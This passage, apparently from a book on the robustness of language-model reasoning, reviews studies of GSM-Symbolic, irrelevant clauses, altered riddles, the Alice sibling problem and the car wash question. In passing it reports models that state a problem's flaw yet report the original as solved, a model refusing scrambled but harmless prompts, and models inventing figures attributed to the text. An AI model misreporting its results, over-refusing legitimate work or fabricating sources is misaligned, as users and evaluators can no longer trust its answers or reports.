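The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights. A school word problem contains nearly all the information needed to solve it, so a failure there is harder to attribute to faulty recall.

For several years the usual test was GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 problems that require only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 the best models solved about 95 percent of them. But the problems and their solutions were available on the internet, where developers gather training text, so these scores might partly reflect memory of those problems.

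Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, therefore turned 100 of the test problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), replacing names and numbers with slots. Each slot had a range of permitted values and sometimes a condition, for example that a number must divide evenly so that the answer stays whole. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test. They tested 25 models, from small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Each model was given eight worked examples and wrote out its steps before answering.

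Most models did a little worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied between sets. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing only the numbers, but it still had an effect. The researchers found this effect striking because they would not expect it in a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

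Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied how much there was to work out in each problem. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of 6 + 25 = $31. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the total becomes 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The hardest version also takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which leaves $18. The chat version of Gemma2-9B solved 79.1 percent of the ordinary problems, 68.1 percent with one clause added and 41.8 percent with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92 percent throughout. The longer problems are harder for anyone, so this decline is not brittleness in the sense used here. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some weight to the fact that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, but noted that one extra clause can require more than one extra step.

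### Five small kiwis

The paper's best-known experiment used GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), a set of problems with an added clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question asks for his total.

Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both correctly calculated 88, but then subtracted the five small kiwis to get 83 and answered 185.

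All 25 models did worse with such clauses. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of them solved.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
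| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by more than 65 points from its original level. GPT-4o's score had barely changed when the names and numbers did, but an irrelevant clause lowered it from 94.9 to 63.1 percent. Adding two relevant clauses did not lower o1-preview's score, but adding a single irrelevant one lowered it by about 15 points.

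This is close to what Dreyfus's account of relevance predicts. In the kiwi problem, the models did the arithmetic correctly. Their only error was to treat the size of the fruit as relevant.

The error on another problem is harder to excuse. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, all at current prices. The question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. o1-preview calculated last year's prices, added them up and answered $261.90.

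Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether solved examples would help. Before giving a model a problem with an irrelevant clause, they showed it eight solved versions without the clause. Several models did no better than before, although some weaker ones improved a good deal. When the examples were instead eight other solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored, Llama3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

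"GSM-Symbolic" concluded that current models probably do not reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". On this view, a model subtracts when it reads a phrase like "five of them were smaller" because similar phrases in its training problems called for subtraction. Models also tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context.

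### How much variation chance allows

Part of the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), pointed out that a score on 100 problems is a rough measurement. If a model has the same probability *p* of solving each problem, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is

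√(p(1 − p) / 100).

When *p* is 0.9, this is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The model should then score within 6 points of its average, between 84 and 96, on about 95 percent of sets. Across 50 sets, we should therefore expect a gap of 12 points or slightly more between the best and worst scores, even if the model's ability never changes.

The calculation treats the problems as independent, but all 50 sets use the same 100 templates, and some templates are easier than others. Let *pₜ* be the model's probability of solving a random version of template *t*, and *p* the average of these probabilities. The variance of the number of correct answers in a set is then

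Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = 100·p(1 − p) − Σₜ (pₜ − p)².

The last term is never negative, so differences between templates can only reduce the spread. Suppose a model averages 90 percent. If it has a 0.9 chance on every template, the standard deviation is 3 points. If it always solves 80 templates and has an even chance on the other 20, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If it always solves 90 and never solves the other 10, it scores exactly 90 percent on every set.

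The published results fit this. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1 percent. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points for that average, but the actual figure was 3.0. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the observed spreads were generally narrower than their formula predicted, and attributed this to the shared templates.

So the variation is no larger than chance would produce. Because every model except the o1 models always chose its most probable next token, the randomness came from the names and numbers in the problems. A spread above zero means that a model solves some versions of a template and fails others. In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that this should not happen, because someone who really understands a problem will solve every version of it. They allowed that people occasionally make mistakes, but thought these would be very rare in arithmetic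 this simple.

Ivanova and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers got longer. A model might therefore choose the right steps for every version of a problem and still get some of the sums wrong. The spread in scores across versions doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong steps or made arithmetic errors.

The same doubt applies to the small average decline on the new versions. One template comes from a problem about 62 toys, but it only allows totals from 100 to 500, so it can never reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall decline of 5.9 points. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no statistically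 significant difference between the original problems and the new ones, three did significantly worse on the new ones, and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions but rejected the assumptions.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models with a method that accounts for the shared templates. Eight showed a significant change in performance. The new problems contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in some of the eight. In five, the effect disappeared whenever the format of the worked examples changed. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the study found no explanation except that they were repeating patterns learned in training. This repetition therefore seems to be real, but much less common than the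 original paper implied.

None of this explains the fall in scores on GSM-NoOp, the benchmark that includes the kiwi problem. Ivanova and colleagues found the fall statistically significant for every model and considered it the most interesting result in the paper.

### Whether the clauses were irrelevant

Another objection to the kiwi result is that some of the added clauses may have been relevant. A replication in March 2026 tested this with the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

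The replication could not use the original problems because Apple released its templates but never the GSM-NoOp data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems, using the published examples as a guide. The experimenters removed the malformed ones, which left 945. Accuracy on these fell much as it had in 2024.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classify each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It rated only 117 of the 945 (12.4 percent) as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

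In one clause that passed, there was a bulk discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. In another, four of the boys in the problem were siblings of some of the girls. In one of the clauses that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Ignoring that clause when adding up the player's points would probably be a mistake.

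This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the pattern-matching explanation, in which a model turns every number into an operation. Such a model would have subtracted the four siblings or applied the discount, and GPT-4o did neither. GPT-4o was also one of the models whose scores fell so far in 2024, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of clause.

The audit has a weakness, though, because the auditor, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model. If language models share a tendency to use details they should ignore, GPT-5.5 may have judged some clauses ambiguous for that reason. The audit would then have removed valid tests of this tendency along with the faulty questions. Some of its decisions suggest this. For example, it rejected a clause mentioning that some items "last month" cost €12 each, although last month's price has no obvious bearing on what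 someone pays today. By that standard, it might well have also rejected the inflation problem, which o1-preview plainly got wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, but its agreement with GPT-5.5 was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus passed about 36 percent of the clauses, more than GPT-5.5 did. The losses on this larger selection were still indistinguishable from zero, so the main result does not depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. But 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses would have passed.

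The replication therefore shows that a fall the size of the one reported in 2024 can come mostly from clauses that might reasonably change the answer, though it doesn't show that the 2024 result was an artefact. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question is weak evidence of anything, since people who understand the question would often give the same answer.

### Why a stated detail seems to matter

Suppose someone says that eight people are coming to dinner, two of them babies, and asks how many chairs to put out. Most people would answer six. They would assume the speaker mentioned the babies for a reason, and infer that babies don't need chairs even though nobody said so.

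The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation in general depends on this assumption. Listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant, and they interpret remarks to fit that expectation. In the kiwi problem, the word "but" strengthens the expectation, because it usually introduces something that qualifies what came before. If small fruit did not count, perhaps because a buyer refused to accept it, the clause would be a natural way to say so.

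By convention, school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a pupil who is unsure what to do with a number is usually right to use it somewhere. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models learned much the same thing, because their training problems contained only necessary information. They presented this as a sign of pattern matching, but it could equally be a sound inference from experience. Pattern matching and sound inference lead to the same answers in ordinary school problems.

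Understanding a situation can therefore involve treating a stated detail as relevant. In the dinner example, someone who insisted on eight chairs would have misunderstood.

But the expectation of relevance only explains why a solver would look for a use for the detail, not why it would settle on a bad one. Babies sit in high chairs or on laps, but a small kiwi is still a kiwi, so someone who understands both situations will subtract the babies and not the kiwis. The models that answered 185 gave no reason for leaving out the small fruit, such as that Oliver had thrown it away. A careful person might also have mentioned the doubt by answering, for example, "190, or 185 if the small ones don't count", although this would earn no extra credit on a test scored only by the final number.

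The experiment with eight solved examples also counts against conversational relevance as a full explanation. After seeing eight solutions in a row that ignore a stray detail, a cooperative listener would realise that this questioner includes stray details, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not adjust. The original interpretation therefore remains somewhat plausible for small models of that period. For GPT-4o and its successors, the audit makes it more plausible that they misread the questioner's intention than that they cannot ignore numbers.

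### The wrong plan, carried out correctly

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the source of the error inside Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open-weight model. They first studied how it solves ordinary problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. Solving it means setting aside the story about ducks, planning the operations (subtract twice, then multiply), putting the numbers into the plan, and calculating that she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day.

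They found signs of these steps, in this order, across the network's 80 layers, which process the text one after another. At the point in the text just before the answer, information about names and objects stopped being detectable in the network's activity at around layer 22. The particular numbers appeared at around layer 40, and the answer formed between that layer and the last.

To find the planning step, researchers paired each problem with a version that needed one extra operation, then copied the network's activity on the shorter problem into its run on the longer one. Copying at an early layer made the network behave as if it had been given the shorter problem. By layer 36 the effect had fallen to about a fifth of that size, which suggests that the network had already formed its plan for the longer problem.

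Qu and Gomes also wrote their own irrelevant clauses, again because Apple's were unavailable. They traced the errors these clauses caused to the planning stage, and within it to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads pushed the network towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group let the model solve 51 percent of the problems it had failed. Disabling either group made it fail problems it normally solved.

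This suggests that a simple choice between reasoning and pattern matching is wrong, at least for this model. The network seems to have an orderly procedure for word problems, and the irrelevant clause leads it to apply that procedure with the wrong plan. But the study can't show whether the wrong plan was unreasonable, because a network that sensibly excluded the small kiwis would also form a plan with an extra subtraction.

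### Newer models and other changes

Later tests have used a wider range of changes. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems Apple used, with paraphrases, spelling errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences and other changes at five levels of severity. A language model checked that the added sentences were irrelevant.

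These sentences barely affected the two stronger models in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a measure that gives more weight to the most heavily altered problems, o4-mini scored 0.97, compared with an accuracy of 0.98 on the unaltered problems, and Gemini scored 0.95, compared with 0.94. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. If the check was sound, ambiguity can't explain that drop, so the old weakness persisted in at least one widely used model. Contradictory instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem, lowered the scores of all four models.

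In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They altered the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reversed every word, some interleaved two problems, and some wrote the text back and forth across a grid. The researchers nearly always told the model exactly how to undo the change.

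Averaged over all 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while five open-weight models lost more, up to 53 percent for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but this is weak evidence about its mathematical ability because the loss came mainly from its refusal to answer many of the scrambled prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt at manipulation.

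Some of these losses are also poor evidence of brittleness, because unscrambling a page of text is extra work and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing. A person with a pencil could decode the grids but might well make copying errors before reaching the mathematics. The results are better evidence of a gap between models. Qwen3-30B, which did well on the unaltered problems, scored zero on some versions that break words into single letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth horizontally and 65 percent when it ran vertically.

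Ordinary typing errors can lower the accuracy of even frontier models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one character in 10 percent of the words with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Averaged over four tests, only one of them mathematical, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With thinking switched on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the open-weight models in the same study, so the length of the text was not the problem.

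Part of this loss may come from typing errors that change the problem itself. A typing error in a number produces another valid number, and nothing in the question reveals the original, so a model that correctly solves the problem it received will be marked wrong. When Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models on GSM8K, an error in a number made a previously correct answer wrong 77 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for errors elsewhere. The 33 percent figure is stronger evidence of brittleness, because people read through most misspelled words without difficulty.

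### Problems that have no answer

A solver that treats every stated detail as relevant may also treat every problem as solvable. Golsefid tested this by altering the 100 problems to make them unanswerable. All four models flagged missing essential information 92 to 95 percent of the time. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Otherwise they generally did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four at solving problems, flagged impossible premises 47 percent of the time.

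*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example of the same contrast. One problem requires a total in dollars but gives no price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that nobody could work out the total. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. This answer is defensible, since "given that" can mean "suppose that". Other answers in the study are less defensible. Models sometimes introduced an invented figure with the words "The passage states", although the figure was not in the passage.

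Golsefid's study used models from 2024 and 2025. Yang and Wang (2026) ran a related engineering test on newer models in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and one made physically impossible by a single changed detail. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The other measurements imply that the left end lifts off the bed, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end moving down. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be faulty, but it allowed the answer "cannot solve".

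Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older or smaller models did much worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 rejecting 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejecting 2. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems, while GPT-5.5 solved only 16 but rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones.

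Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received between them. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. In the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, then calculated the lift-off without it. A program that read only the reported status would miss the contradiction.

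The same three models did worse on 20 pairs of more standard mechanics problems. They failed to reject 23 of the 60 impossible versions and stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies, so even recent models sometimes accept an impossible premise without comment. Yang and Wang also retested four models after replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for an explanation of any flaw. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

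## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Models can memorize famous riddles more easily than school word problems because many websites print the same text with the same answer. Researchers test whether a model works out its answer or recalls it by changing a detail in a well-known riddle so that the answer becomes different or obvious. A model that relies on recall will still give the original answer.

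In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse's name is answering the original riddle instead of the changed one.

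Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built 30 pairs like this one. They gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking turned off. The models solved 84.9 percent of the originals but only 50.7 percent of the versions with the trick removed. A hundred human participants did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5 percent of them and 50.5 percent of the originals. The models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took them literally, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick more than a third of the time.

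To check whether memorization caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could recite a riddle more accurately, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that familiarity with the original causes some of the errors.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no answer to the original version to fall back on. Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions. "What do you call a fly with wings?" has a literal answer, but a listener who expects questions to have a point might reasonably suspect a joke. The researchers reduced this problem by accepting unexpected answers that were logically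 valid.

### A hard puzzle made easy

The same method works on puzzles that need mathematics. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand to make its answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

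The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, the purple and yellow counts each fall by one and the maroon count rises by two. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the difference between maroon and either of them changes by three. Meetings between other pairs of colours work the same way, so the remainder when any of these differences is divided by 3 never changes. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. Those two counts would therefore have to start with a difference divisible by 3, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

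The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was invalid. It adapted the argument about remainders to show that they do not rule out an all-maroon island, then concluded that one was possible, which doesn't follow. It never mentioned pairing purple with yellow. The scores below depend only on the final answer, so this answer counts as a success.

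GPT-4o solved 75.3 percent of all 97 original puzzles but 19.6 percent of the easy versions, and the reasoning model o3 solved 87.6 percent of the originals and 74.2 percent of the easy versions. In 22 of its 97 answers to the easy versions, o1 reproduced the solution to the original almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. The table gives the percentages of these puzzles that five of the models solved.

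| Model | Original | Made easy | Made easy and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better after the rewording, by between 5 and 19 points. Since the logic had not changed, the familiar wording must have caused some of the errors. It may not have caused all of them, because o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. But a puzzle about football fans who change sides in pairs still looks much like the one about chameleons, so familiarity may also explain some of the remaining loss.

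In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. Whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer, they rewrote the puzzle to exclude it, which makes ambiguity a less likely cause of the decline.

### How many sisters Alice's brother has

A model can also fail on a puzzle that isn't famous. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has seven, because Alice is his sister too. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested the leading models of the time on four versions of this question with different small numbers. GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 percent. Most of the others were right less than 20 percent of the time, and some, including Cohere's Command R+, were never right.

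Accuracy varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance cannot explain this difference over 60 attempts at each version, though it can explain most of the variation in Apple's arithmetic tests. The versions also differed in whether they mentioned brothers or sisters first, so the numbers may not have been the only cause, but the order should not affect accuracy either.

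When the models were wrong, they most often gave the number of Alice's own sisters, which leaves Alice out. They could still answer easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Counting the girls requires the same sum, Alice plus her sisters, so the models could do the arithmetic and recognise that Alice is a girl. They failed when they had to count sisters from her brother's position. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, even though the word "she" had already made this clear.

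Many wrong answers came with confident justifications. Claude 3 Opus wrote that it had double-checked its solution and found no mistakes. Command R+ wrote that its wrong conclusion was "straightforward and clear", and sometimes justified a wrong answer with remarks about non-binary gender. When the researchers encouraged models to look for errors, most agreed but then failed to find them.

This result is now largely out of date. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview was right nearly every time on all four versions and on a harder problem about cousins. It was less reliable on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where its accuracy ranged from below 60 percent to above 80 percent depending on a single number in the puzzle.

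### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026 another simple question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

The question mentions a distance, which favours walking, but not the fact that decides the matter. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) sets out the missing reasoning formally. In ordinary language, it runs as follows:

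1. The goal is a clean car.
2. A car wash will do the washing.
3. A car wash can only wash a car that is in the same place.
4. The car is with its owner, not at the car wash.
5. So any plan that works must move the car, and walking does not.

People rarely state steps 3 and 4 because they take them for granted. Dreyfus thought a programmer could never finish writing down this kind of knowledge.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by the software company Opper. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Over ten further attempts, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5 percent chose driving, though some of the others may have clicked without thinking.

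Some models gave the right answer for bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. In the ten later attempts, it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

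One possible defence is that step 4 is only an assumption, since the car might already be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested something close to this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts per condition. The model never chose driving when given only the question. Adding details about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to only 30 percent, so uncertainty about the car's location can't be the main cause of the failure. Instructing the model to set out the situation and the task before answering raised the rate to 85 percent.

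That improvement is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score when given the same instructions alone. When the experimenter placed the instructions inside longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the score fell to 0 percent with one prompt and 30 percent with another.

### Recall, repair or a missing condition

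These failures could have three causes. The model may repeat a memorised answer despite the changed wording. It may treat the question as a misquoted version of a famous riddle and answer the original. Or it may fail to supply an unstated condition. Each explanation predicts a different response to further changes in the question.

| Change to the question | Memorised answer | Assumed misquotation | Missing condition |
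|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same logic | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| A note that the wording is deliberate | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| The condition stated outright | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises |

The rewording experiment favours the first two explanations for failures on altered puzzles, but it can't distinguish between them. Testing how well models recite a riddle can't either, because a model that knows the original well also has more reason to suspect a misquotation. A note in the prompt that the wording is deliberate would distinguish them, but Fascendini and colleagues used one fixed prompt without such a note. If a model is silently correcting what it takes to be a mistake, its error is partly one of communication, and it could avoid the error by mentioning the correction.

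Fascendini and colleagues considered a related defence, that looking for a trick is rational because riddles nearly always have one. They replied that a model should still check whether the question needs a trick. That seems right for the cowboy riddle, where the model only has to count three days.

The car wash question is different because it was not an altered version of a famous riddle. Models may have learned that short distances are for walking, but they had no stock answer to this question to recall. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated whether they take the missing condition into account at all. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For seven open-weight models, they measured

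s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where d is the distance and p is the probability the model gives to each answer. A positive s means that the model favours walking. For the coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because walking never works.

In all seven models, s instead fell with distance in much the same way for both trips:

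s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

with an average shift δ between −2.0 and −10.1. The models therefore did register that the car wash was different, since δ pushed them towards driving. But they weighed this against the short distance when it should have settled the matter. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

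The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, not because it treated the condition as decisive. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, s was only 0.9. A shift of −2.5 takes that to −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. Anyone who asked it only the famous question would have concluded that it understood the problem. These measurements cover only immediate answers, so they don't show what the models would answer if they could think first.

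Li and colleagues next wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the condition and reverses the right choice. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, can turn something too heavy to carry into something portable. Human raters confirmed the right choice in each case. The score for a pair of questions is

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model makes the choice the condition requires when it applies, and p_R is how often it makes that same choice after the condition has been removed. A model that always picks the cautious option gets a perfect p_A and an S of zero.

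| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed. The table still shows an error that the car wash question alone could not reveal. Claude Opus 4.6 essentially never missed a condition that applied, but when a condition had been removed, it still acted on it 18 percent of the time.

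Models still had particular trouble with questions where the person had to bring an object along, as with the car. Averaged over the ten models in this test, p_A was 0.73 for these questions and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time. Stating the condition outright mainly helped the models that had been missing it, as the third explanation predicts.

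### Conditions that models mention and then ignore

A model that leaves out a condition may still be able to state it when asked. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-5.5. The other ten models did so less often.

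Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. How the models failed is more informative. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, mentioned the problem but complied anyway on 44 percent of the requests. When the researchers later asked it and three other models about such cases without the surrounding task, each identified the impossibility more than 90 percent of the time.

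Wu and colleagues concluded that models have the relevant common sense but the task suppresses it. This is convincing for the cases they asked about again, but in all of those the model had already mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did not mention the problem on 31.1 percent of the requests, and the follow-up did not cover such failures.

They also found that telling a model to check whether a task was feasible greatly raised its score. Since every request in the test was impossible, a model that only became more suspicious would also score higher. Li and colleagues can check for this with their pairs. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it did no better where a condition applied, and it was slightly more likely to treat a removed condition as if it still applied.

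The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026. In the mechanics test described earlier, later models such as GPT-6-Astra rejected every impossible problem, which suggests they may do better here too. But those problems contained an explicit contradiction, whereas the car wash question requires a model to supply an unstated fact.

### When a test question becomes famous

Once a question has spread across the internet, developers may train the next model on it, deliberately or not, so that model's correct answer is weak evidence of judgment.

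The Alice problem is a likely example. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. The new model was almost always right on three of the four published versions. The researchers then tried a related, unpublished problem. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? The answer is again seven, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply.

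To see whether training could produce this pattern, they finetuned a small Llama model on versions of the original problem. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions. It still did well when Bob replaced Alice in the same puzzle, but did badly on the unpublished problem. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Claude 3 Opus, which came out before the Alice problem was public, also did very badly on the unpublished problem, so that problem may have been harder for Anthropic's models.

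The Llama result also shows that changing a name is not enough to make a useful variant, because a model can learn to add one to the number of sisters and apply that rule to any family described in the same way. The change has to make the learned shortcut give a wrong answer. A program can generate many such variants of logic puzzles. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) changes one character's statement and requires the new puzzle to have exactly one solution, different from the old one. Someone who can solve the original should find the new puzzle about equally hard, while a model that has memorised the original will get it wrong.

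Li and colleagues suggest changing the errand in the car wash question. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, walking is the better choice. A model that has learned to say "drive" from the famous question will get this one wrong.

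## Puzzles made longer until accuracy collapses

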